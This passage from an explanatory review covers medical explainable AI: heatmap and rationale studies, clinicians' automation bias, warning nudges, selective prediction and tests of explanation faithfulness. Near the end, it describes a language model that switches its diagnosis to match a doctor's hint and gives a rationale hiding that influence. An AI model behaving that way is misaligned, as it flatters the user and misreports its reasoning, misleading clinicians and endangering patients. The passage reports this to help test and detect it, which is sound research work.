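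In one study, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with its prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Of the decisions that surgeons changed in response to the heatmaps, 31% were changes for the worse or otherwise incorrect. Ud Din and colleagues cite the whole rise of 6 percentage points as an example of a positive effect on decisions, although 5.2 of those points came before the surgeons saw any heatmap.

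Other studies that isolated the effect of explanations also found little benefit. Sixteen orthopaedists were no more accurate when heatmaps accompanied the AI's predictions. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations did not change the clinicians' reported trust and made their diagnoses less accurate.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations helped dermatologists diagnose melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, more accurately on average. The 76 participants received predictions alone in one phase and predictions with explanations in another. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. Individually, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. In an earlier study of a similar system, *Dermatologist-like explainable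 AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations also increased dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their diagnoses compared with AI without explanations.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports less favourable results than the imaging review. Of 13 studies that tested how explanations affect performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that clinicians did worse than with unexplained AI. Four studies reported that explanations increased trust, three that they decreased it and three that they had no effect. Some of the decreases were desirable because they occurred when the explanation accompanied wrong advice.

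The evidence behind all these totals is also fairly weak. Of the 51 imaging studies, 33 had ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias, including the neurosurgeon study, the breast cancer study and the emergency department trial. The prediction therefore seems more likely than the explanation to account for most of the reported gains in accuracy, although the melanoma result shows that a well-designed explanation can add something.

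### The skin disease study

Explanations may also affect experts and non-experts differently. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, with separate experiments on 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. These numbers come from the preprint. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, *Nature Medicine* published the final article on 4 August 2026.

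Members of the public judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a nevus (an ordinary mole). The AI was right on ten of them. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see the AI's prediction and confidence score, either alone or with a heatmap, similar images or a written rationale. A separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote the rationale to fit whatever the diagnostic model had predicted. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it, mostly because people became better at recognising ordinary moles. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

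| What people saw | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written rationale | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with the prediction alone, the rationales made both the gain in accuracy when the AI was right and the loss when it was wrong about one and a half times as large. They led people to follow the AI more, but did not help them tell good advice from bad. Accuracy still rose overall, by about 7.7 points ((10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1)/12), because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Had it been right only half the time, the same behaviour would have lowered accuracy by almost four points. The people who deferred most, those who never got a photograph right when the AI got it wrong, were also less accurate before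 they saw any advice (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for everyone else).

The rationales rarely included invented signs of disease. More often they relied on vague criteria that the photograph met only partly or unclearly. In one case, the AI called a harmless but unusual mole a melanoma, and the rationale was that its two halves didn't match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign for melanoma, but harmless moles can be asymmetrical too. A dermatologist knows this, but to someone without medical training, the diagnosis seems to follow from a true observation about the picture.

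Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's account of the research, that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The preprint's evidence for this is less direct. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but the explanation had low ratings, people gained more from written rationales than from heatmaps or similar images. This shows that a poor rationale can still persuade people, but nobody compared a vague rationale with a precise one for the same photograph.

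The physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, which showed a range of skin diseases. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The prediction without an explanation helped most and the written rationale least, but the 8.1-point difference between them was not statistically significant. Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the physicians' expertise. Unlike a layperson, who may form an initial opinion from the rationale, a physician can use it to test a diagnosis they already have in mind.

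That account is plausible, but the physicians' resistance is hard to measure because their accuracy started at only about 11% and couldn't fall much further. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would score the same. Better evidence of resistance is that 320 medical students who did the same task deferred to the AI more often than the physicians did. The physicians must also have passed over a good deal of correct advice, because the AI was right about 79% of the time, but their first choice was right only about 33% of the time even with its help.

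Written rationales did improve how well the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with rationales and 0.08 without AI. But the AI's advice could still sway them. When physicians saw it before giving their own diagnosis, the share who were right only when the AI was right went up, and it rose most, by 19 percentage points, among those who received written rationales.

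## Automation bias and whether explanations reduce it

Physicians in the skin disease study relied more on the AI when they saw its advice before giving their own diagnosis. That may have been sensible, or it may have been automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice in place of one's own scrutiny, even when the advice is wrong. Researchers first described this bias in aviation. In medicine, developers and regulators have hoped that explanations would counter it by giving clinicians something to scrutinise.

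*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. In a commission error, the clinician acts on wrong advice. The doctor treating the woman with the pacemaker would make this error by giving her only diuretics because the model favoured heart failure, when a second look at her history would have suggested pneumonia. In an omission error, the clinician misses something because the program didn't flag it. Explanations that highlight part of an image could make omissions more likely. According to Ziadeh and Knoche's *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), people who tire of searching through images or text may look only at what the AI has highlighted.

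### Anchoring, deference and under-reliance

Anchoring is the pull of an early number or suggestion on a later judgement, whether it comes from a machine, a colleague or a referral letter. Suppose the woman's doctor first puts the probability of heart failure at 40%, then sees the model's 72% and settles on 56%. Psychologists measure this movement as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

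The weight here is (56 − 40)/(72 − 40) = 0.5, so the doctor moved halfway. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. The weight doesn't show whether the doctor stopped thinking. One doctor might move halfway after rechecking the X-ray and another without looking at it again, and only the second would be showing automation bias.

Moving halfway towards advice can be the best policy when the two estimates are independent and about equally accurate, because averaging them cancels some of the errors in each. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that treats giving advice a weight of about 0.5, or moving about halfway, as generally rational, and other research in which people moved only about 30% of the way. This suggests that people often use advice too little. A clinician who rejects correct advice and keeps a wrong diagnosis is under-relying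 on the model, and the patient is no better off than if the clinician had followed a wrong prediction.

Deferring to a more accurate model is different from automation bias. Suppose a junior doctor who is right about 70% of the time on some question follows a model that is right 95% of the time. The doctor will follow it into a few errors but will be right far more often than before. If nothing in the patient's record could have exposed those errors, the doctor has done nothing wrong. The term automation bias fits best when the clinician had the knowledge and evidence to reject the advice but did not use them. Researchers can rarely observe this directly in experiments, so they count errors instead.

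### Counting harmful switches

The most direct way to measure automation bias is to record the clinician's answer before and after the advice. In a harmful switch, the clinician starts with the right answer, receives wrong advice and ends up wrong. In a helpful switch, correct advice leads the clinician to replace a wrong answer with the right one. Dividing the number of harmful switches by a stated number of cases gives a rate of automation bias.

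In an invented example, a doctor working alone correctly diagnoses 70 of 100 patients, and a model correctly diagnoses 85. The doctor then sees the model's advice and may change any answer.

| Doctor at first | Model's advice | Patients | What the doctor does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 61 | Keeps the answer | 61 |
| Right | Wrong | 9 | Switches in 6 | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | Switches in 15 | 15 |
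| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Stays wrong | 0 |

The doctor's accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, but six patients who would have had the right diagnosis now have a wrong one. Reporting only the average would hide these errors and make the model look like a success. The rate of harmful switches is 6% of all 100 patients, or 67% of the nine patients for whom a harmful switch was possible. Both figures are correct, but the first depends on how often the model is wrong, while the second measures how often the doctor abandons a correct diagnosis when the model is wrong.

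Neither rate separates bias from reasonable deference. If the doctor had always adopted the model's answer, they would have made nine harmful switches instead of six, but reached 85 correct diagnoses instead of 79. The doctor in the table missed more correct diagnoses by leaving nine of the 24 correctable mistakes uncorrected than by making the six harmful switches.

### Tumour cells and a ten-second clock

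Rosbach and colleagues counted switches among 28 people who work in pathology: 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of staff. More than half had over 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue, and did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumour cells. If a pathologist judges a sample to be above the threshold when it is below it, the sequencing may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

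The AI was a small model for detecting cells, based on a 2019 design, that the team trained on breast cancer images. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Current technology could do far better, but the model's mistakes were real, which is unusual in this research.

In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (about 7%), a participant followed the AI from the right side of the sequencing threshold to the wrong side. In 29, a participant followed it from the wrong side to the right side, so the switches did slightly more harm than good to the decision about sequencing. The participants' estimates still became more accurate on average. Their mean distance from the true value fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the clock and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Both results can hold because a small change from 24% to 26% crosses the threshold,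 while a large change from 70% to 50% doesn't.

Time pressure did not make harmful switches more frequent, with 19 in 280 assessments both with and without it, but it did seem to make them worse. The final estimates in these cases were off by 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues attribute this to greater reliance on the AI, since a measure of how far participants moved towards its estimate rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. That rise was statistically significant, but they did not test the difference in the size of the errors. With 19 cases in each group and widely scattered errors, the standard error of that difference is roughly 6 points, so an 8-point difference could be chance.

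The 7% probably includes some switches that the AI did not cause. No participant repeated the task without AI, and a pathologist who reads a borderline image as 24% one week might well read it as 26% two weeks later. The same problem affects the study's estimate of anchoring, which gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.44 in the final answer and the participant's first figure 0.55. A fresh reading and a partly accurate AI both tend towards the true value, so they would agree to some extent even if the participant ignored the AI.

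The display always included explanations, in the form of marked cells and typical examples (prototypes) of what the model had learned, so the harmful switches happened despite them. Rosbach and colleagues suspect that the prototypes may have increased reliance. A trial would have to give explanations to some clinicians and withhold them from others to show whether they raise or lower the rate of harmful switches.

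### Heatmaps on a deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports such a trial. The trial covered the same three diagnoses as the Michigan model, which several of the same researchers had built. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read written cases (vignettes) of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and COPD had each contributed, making three assessments per vignette.

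The clinicians began with two vignettes without AI, which set the baseline. They then saw six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The Hospitalist reports that a ninth vignette came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions, while the other 231 saw only the predictions.

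One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The trial's image models dated from 2022 or earlier and were built for one narrow task, and current systems can do much more. But the trial tested how clinicians respond to a model with a known fault, and newer models can have faults too.

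Without AI, 73.0% of the clinicians' assessments were correct. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with the range of values that the data reasonably support.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
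| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy about four times as much as the standard predictions raised it. Most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. Heatmaps recovered 2.3 percentage points of the lost accuracy, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they could have made the loss worse or recovered more than half of it. The trial therefore found no reliable benefit but did not rule one out. Heatmaps also added little with the standard model, where accuracy was 1.5 points higher with them than without.

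Sarah Jabbour, the trial's first author, told The Hospitalist that the maps were meant to be obvious, because the model was using only parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease. The team had expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the predictions.

To do that, a clinician has to take several steps, and the trial doesn't show where people stopped. They must first look at the map, and the eye-tracking experiment in the previous section suggests they may not look any more carefully when advice is unsafe. They must then know what the colours mean. Jabbour said in the university's account that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A yellow patch over a collarbone shows that this region affected the prediction, but not that the model has detected old age. A clinician who worked that out might still hesitate to dismiss the prediction, because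 pneumonia is common in old people.

An odd-looking map is also weak evidence of a faulty model if good models produce odd maps too, as the original Michigan model did when its maps highlighted windpipes and pacemakers. A clinician who has learned to tolerate such maps has less reason to react when one highlights a collarbone.

Even a clinician who rejects the prediction has already seen a high score for pneumonia, and anchoring may keep the final judgement close to that score. This can happen even when a map correctly shows which parts of the image influenced the prediction. An inaccurate rationale would give the clinician even less help in judging the prediction.

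### Physicians with training in AI

Training might help if clinicians fail because they don't understand AI. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a trial in Pakistan with physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. The results appeared as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, and could consult their usual reference works and recommendations from GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes.

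Participants could choose whether to use the recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians who didn't know each participant's group scored the answers for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next diagnostic steps. The group given unchanged advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given advice with errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with errors.

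Those averages may understate the effect of the errors, because the second group also had three vignettes with correct advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the drop in correct first choices on the three with wrong advice was about twice as large, or roughly 29 points.

But part of the gap isn't automation bias, because the trial compared good advice with bad advice and had no group without AI. A physician who would have missed a diagnosis alone, but gets it with correct advice and misses it with corrupted advice, adds to the gap even though the bad advice didn't spoil a correct judgement. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, since everyone had taken it. It does show that physicians were still open to errors of this kind after 20 hours of training.

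The trial used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI has since replaced. A newer model would make fewer mistakes of its own, but that matters less here because the errors were inserted deliberately to test how physicians respond to them.

### Experience and familiar tasks

Experience protects clinicians to some degree. The largest effects come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was right, radiologists of every level rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

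These falls in accuracy are far larger than those in the respiratory failure trial. One reason may be that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, which made some deference reasonable when 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The falls are also measured from accuracy with correct advice, as in the GPT-4o trial, and a radiologist working alone might have scored below 80%. Still, the very experienced radiologists had the same introduction to the product as the others and resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often.

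Other studies also link experience to less automation bias. In the pathology study, participants with over 15 years of experience moved less towards the AI than those with under five, by about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation of breast imaging decisions with 20 residents, found a marked protective effect of training level but calls for larger studies to confirm it. Experience also has a drawback because, as Rosbach and colleagues point out, a clinician who discounts advice in general will discount good advice too.

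Ziadeh and Knoche are more optimistic, and suggest that much of the automation bias in the literature comes from participants who have no incentive to check the advice. They reviewed studies of people analysing data with AI, in medicine and other fields, and nine had found automation bias while four had not. Of the studies that found bias, five used paid online workers, who judged such things as whether a criminal would reoffend, and two used experts on tasks they did not do at work. Where experts did a task from their own job, three studies found much weaker evidence of bias and four found none. (The groups add up to ten studies with bias rather than nine, so the counts are approximate.)

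Some of it probably does. But the participants in the respiratory failure trial were clinicians who treat such patients, and they still lost 11 points. The radiologists were also doing a familiar task, reading mammograms. Familiarity with the task doesn't seem to be enough to prevent automation bias, at least when errors in the advice take effort to detect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more often as its output becomes harder to check independently. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification.

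Motivation may explain more of the remaining difference. In a vignette study, even an expert on a familiar task has no patient to worry about and can finish quickly. Ziadeh and Knoche's explanation would then also apply to the clinical trials, and clinicians in hospitals might rely on wrong advice less than those trials suggest.

### Forming a judgement before seeing the advice

One remedy is for the clinician to record a diagnosis before seeing the model's. The clinician can then compare the two, and the model's advice can't steer their first look at the patient's data. Ziadeh and Knoche cite three studies in which experts used AI more appropriately and decided more accurately when they formed a hypothesis first and then used the AI to test it. They also cite evidence that people rely more on recommendations they see before forming a view. The results of the skin disease study are consistent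 with these findings.

The evidence is still thin, and the remedy has a risk. A doctor who has already written down "pneumonia" may defend it when the model correctly suggests heart failure. In the invented example of 100 patients, the doctor always gave an answer first and still left nine correctable mistakes in place. Committing to an answer might prevent some of the six harmful switches but add to those nine mistakes. Whether it would do more good than harm depends on how often the model is right when the two disagree, which in the example was 24 times out of 33.

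The order also matters for measurement. Researchers who want to count switches must ask for a first answer, and asking may make participants more careful than they would be at work. Jabbour and colleagues avoided this in the respiratory failure trial by measuring the baseline on different vignettes, so they could compare averages but not identify individual switches. Rosbach and colleagues left two weeks between the two answers, so participants had probably forgotten most of their first ones.

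### Warnings about particular answers

Another remedy is to keep the advice on the screen and add a warning. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 physicians who had training in AI. There were again six vignettes, and the AI's recommendations for three of them contained deliberate errors. Physicians could choose whether to consult the recommendations, which came from ChatGPT-5.1, a late-2025 model much newer than GPT-4o but no longer OpenAI's latest.

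Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw a two-part behavioural nudge, a prompt meant to influence a choice without restricting it. The first part showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, so that physicians would know roughly how often to expect mistakes. The second part showed an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The researchers calculated these by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families.

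Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be trivial or substantial. Because the trial tested both parts of the nudge together, it is unclear which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely, since a benchmark score is the same for every case and physicians can't use it to identify which three of six recommendations to distrust.

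The traffic light may have done better than a heatmap or a rationale because it shows how other models rated ChatGPT's answer, rather than how ChatGPT reached it. That is closer to a second opinion, and the physician doesn't have to interpret it. But it works only if the other models detect the mistake. People had inserted these errors into advice that ChatGPT would otherwise have given correctly, which may have made them easy to detect. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may share the mistakes they make on their own. In that case a wrong recommendation would get a green light, and the physician might trust it more than they would without the light.

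### Withholding the doubtful answers

Selective prediction, which Gitau favours, goes further by hiding the advice in cases where it might mislead. Designers usually assume that a clinician who receives no prediction will decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians in nine US states and 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure.

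The model was the same type as the Michigan model and gave each of the three diseases a score from 0 to 100. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw every score. For the other group, the program replaced only the wrong scores with a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. To continue, clinicians in this group had to confirm that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the disease.

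The table covers only the predictions the program flagged for withholding, nearly all of which were wrong. A treatment decision counted as correct if the clinician gave the standard drug for a disease the patient had, or didn't give it for a disease the patient didn't have.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
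| Disease present but untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Disease absent but treated | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The wrong predictions had lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, and withholding them recovered 5 of those points. It also removed almost all of the extra unnecessary treatments. But clinicians left as many patients who needed a drug untreated as when they saw the wrong predictions, and significantly more than when they had no AI. Overall accuracy was 55% with the wrong predictions withheld and 62% with no AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

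Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons for the missed treatments. Clinicians may take a missing score as a sign that the disease is absent, despite the message. Or the diseases that still have scores may come to mind more easily and seem more likely. The woman's doctor might see a score of 72 for heart failure and none for pneumonia, prescribe diuretics and not consider antibiotics. In acute respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one, so the higher overall accuracy doesn't necessarily benefit patients.

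The missed treatments came mainly from the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool at work. Their rate of missed treatments was 13 points higher with AI than without it, compared with 2 points higher for the 78 clinicians who had used one. Clinicians might learn with experience what it means when the model flags nothing, but the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the study was not designed to compare these groups. Wrong predictions also lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, compared with 10 points among physicians.

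This was also an unusually good version of selective prediction, because the researchers knew the right answers and used them to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. A hospital program would have to rely on something like the model's own confidence. It would still show some confident errors, which would mislead clinicians as before, and it would hide more of the predictions that could have helped.

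### From vignettes to patients

Almost all of these numbers come from people reading short cases on a screen. They can't examine the patient again, ring a colleague or wait for the next blood test, which are ordinary ways to correct a wrong first impression. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used fixed text or structured tasks rather than live consultations, in which the physician is still gathering information when the advice arrives. Hospital work also brings interruptions and long lists of patients, which could make clinicians check less and which a ten-second countdown imitates poorly.

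Researchers also plant far more errors than a hospital would accept. In the 2023 respiratory failure trial, three of every six predictions came from a biased model, and in each of the two ChatGPT trials, three of six recommendations were corrupt. Small studies need high error rates to measure how clinicians respond to wrong advice, but these rates make the average effect of AI in the studies almost meaningless for practice. Taken at face value, the changes in the 2023 trial imply that predictions without heatmaps would do more harm than good only if more than about one in five came from the biased model (2.9/(2.9 + 11.3) = 20%). With heatmaps, the break-even point would be about one in three. Both figures are rough because the confidence intervals are wide.

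The harm per error might also rise as errors become rarer. A clinician who sees a wrong prediction in every second case has good reason to become suspicious, but one who has seen none for a month may stop checking. The rate of harmful switches among wrong predictions could therefore be higher in practice than in the trials, even if there are fewer harmful switches in total.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that checked for signs of over-reliance during real care. A chatbot called PreA prepared assessments for physicians before they saw the patient. If the physicians had copied those assessments, their clinical notes should have differed from the notes of physicians who worked without PreA. A program used to distinguish the two sets of notes did little better than chance. The two groups also did not differ significantly in history-taking,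 examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans.

The paper calls this compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's text. It is at least better evidence about ordinary practice than a vignette can give. But similar notes could also mean that the chatbot's text mostly matched what the physicians would have written anyway, and the comparison doesn't isolate the cases in which the chatbot was wrong, which are the ones where automation bias does harm. To count those cases, researchers would need the physician's view before the advice, the advice itself and a reliable final diagnosis for each patient. They would also need to know whether a wrong decision reached the patient or someone caught it first, which no vignette can show.

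## Whether an explanation reports what the model did

Clinicians in these trials had to decide how far to trust an explanation without knowing whether it was faithful, and they couldn't have found out by reading it. Testing faithfulness usually means running the model again on altered input.

The basic test is to change or remove the findings an explanation ranks as important and see whether the output changes as predicted. In the invented list for the woman with the pacemaker, BNP contributed 18 points to the 72% estimate for heart failure. If a developer replaces her BNP with values from other patients, the estimate should fall clearly. The drop need not be exactly 18 points, because SHAP averages each finding's contribution over many orders of adding the findings. Changing a finding near the bottom of the list should make little difference. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a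 case study of breast MRI, applies the same standard to heatmaps, which should identify every region that substantially influences the output and no others.

If the model relies mainly on the pacemaker, a faithful heatmap would show a single bright spot there, which looks odd. A heatmap that is brightest over the enlarged heart would be plausible but unfaithful. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a real pneumonia model that sometimes relied on the small L or R that marks the patient's left or right side on an X-ray. When it did, a faithful heatmap would highlight the letter, but a method that always highlighted the lungs would hide the fault.

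### Removing parts of the image

The usual test for heatmaps is the deletion test. In *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025), a program blurs 1.8% of the image's pixels at a time, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the model's score after each step. If the map is faithful, the score should drop early. The insertion test starts with a blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so the score should rise early.

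The score can also drop because an X-ray with a blurred or blank patch over the heart is unlike anything in the training data, so the model may be reacting to the strangeness of the image rather than to the loss of the heart. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* describes an earlier benchmark that retrained the models after removing the highest-ranked pixels, and several heatmap methods did little better than a random ranking. Retraining makes the altered images familiar, but it also produces a different model from the one that needs explaining. The result also depends on the size of the pieces removed, what replaces them, and whether the researcher tracks the score for the predicted diagnosis or the correct one.

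A developer can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a finding the model used didn't matter. If BNP and heart size both point to heart failure, the model may use both, but removing only one at a time may barely change the estimate because the other is enough.

### The randomisation test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested heatmaps by altering the model instead of the image. A heatmap is supposed to depend on what the network has learned, so a map that stays the same after they destroy the learned weights can't be showing what the network learned. The test has four steps.

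1. Take a trained network and make a heatmap for an image, such as a photograph of a bird.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and make the map again.
3. Do the same to the next layer, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. At each stage, compare the new map with the original, both by eye and with measures such as rank correlation, which checks whether the two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance.

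In a second version of the test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of them, which it could do only by memorising them. On new images, the network did no better than guessing. The researchers then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly reassigned diagnoses gave the same explanations as one trained on the true diagnoses, those explanations could not be about how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

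Grad-CAM passed both versions of the test, as did plain gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would change the score. Guided Backpropagation, which computes gradients but discards negative values along the way, failed. Its maps did not change even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without a trained model. Integrated Gradients, another common method, had a mixed result. The bird's outline was still visible after several stages of randomisation, but the pattern of pixels counting for and against the label no longer matched the original. A person judging the map by eye could easily have missed the damage to the network.

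Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the model. A method that highlighted the wrong regions would also pass if those regions differed for each network.

Failing a sanity check is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when tested on images built to contain more than one object, only one of which determined the label, and it highlighted the right object. A photograph of a single bird contains little else to highlight, which may be why the maps of trained and random networks looked alike. The researchers also knew which object the network had to use in the constructed images, whereas nobody knows which part of an ordinary X-ray a network has to use.

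### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' markings

Many medical studies instead compare heatmaps with areas that radiologists have marked. This measures whether the map points to the disease (localisation), not whether it points to what the model used.

The best-known comparison is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. It tested seven heatmap methods on ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference, and a separate group of radiologists did the same task to show how well people agree. One measure was overlap with the reference outline. Another was the hit rate, or how often the heatmap's brightest point, or the single point a radiologist chose, fell inside it.

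Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but on average its hit rate was 29.4% lower than the radiologists' and its overlap 26.6% lower. It did worst on small findings and complicated shapes. One reason may be that its map is only a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell covers a square about 140 pixels across on an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide. Its overlap was higher than the radiologists' for two findings, consolidation and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue).

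The model detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. Saporta and colleagues explain that such a result is hard to interpret because the model may be using something other than the device and the map may be showing this correctly, the model may be using the device and the map may be wrong, or both may be at fault. Even a map that neatly outlines fluid around a lung is a poor explanation if the model based its answer on something else, as Wienholt and colleagues point out. The main comparison also covered only X-rays on which the model had correctly detected the finding, so it shows little about maps that accompany wrong diagnoses.

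Newer work helps to separate these possibilities. Wienholt and colleagues built a network that cuts the X-ray into 64 squares, scores each square separately for each disease, and converts the average score into a probability. A map of those scores shows exactly how much each square contributed, without a post hoc method. The network was about as accurate as a conventional one (AUROC 0.907 against 0.908). On the X-rays from the 2022 comparison, the map's hit rate was 48.5%, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM on the conventional network. So even a map taken directly from the model's calculation missed the radiologists' outlines about half the time. This suggests that models often rely on areas outside the outline, and that a miss is weak evidence of an unfaithful map. The map doesn't show what the network responded to within a square.

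In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether heatmaps can help spot individual errors, the use that matters most to a doctor. They trained two kinds of network on X-rays from one hospital and examined 303,768 decisions by each, at that hospital and at two other sites in the United States and Vietnam. Grad-CAM heatmaps had a hit rate of at most 0.575, against 0.888 for radiologists. For each decision, they also measured how strongly the heatmap was concentrated in the relevant part of the chest. Adding this measure to an error detector that already used the model's confidence never raised the detector's AUROC by more than 0.011. For one of the networks, the relation between concentration and correct answers reversed from one hospital to another, so a rule learned at the first hospital made the detector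 worse at the next. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that hospitals should base their monitoring on the model's confidence.

### Inserting a cue into the question

Researchers can test a written rationale by adding a hint to the question and checking whether the rationale mentions it. Suppose the woman's doctor gives her case to a language model, which answers heart failure. The doctor asks again, adding "I think this is pneumonia", and the model answers pneumonia, citing her age and the haze in her lungs. Everything in the rationale is true of the patient, but it omits the doctor's suggestion, which changed the answer. A doctor who saw only the second answer could mistake it for an independent opinion.

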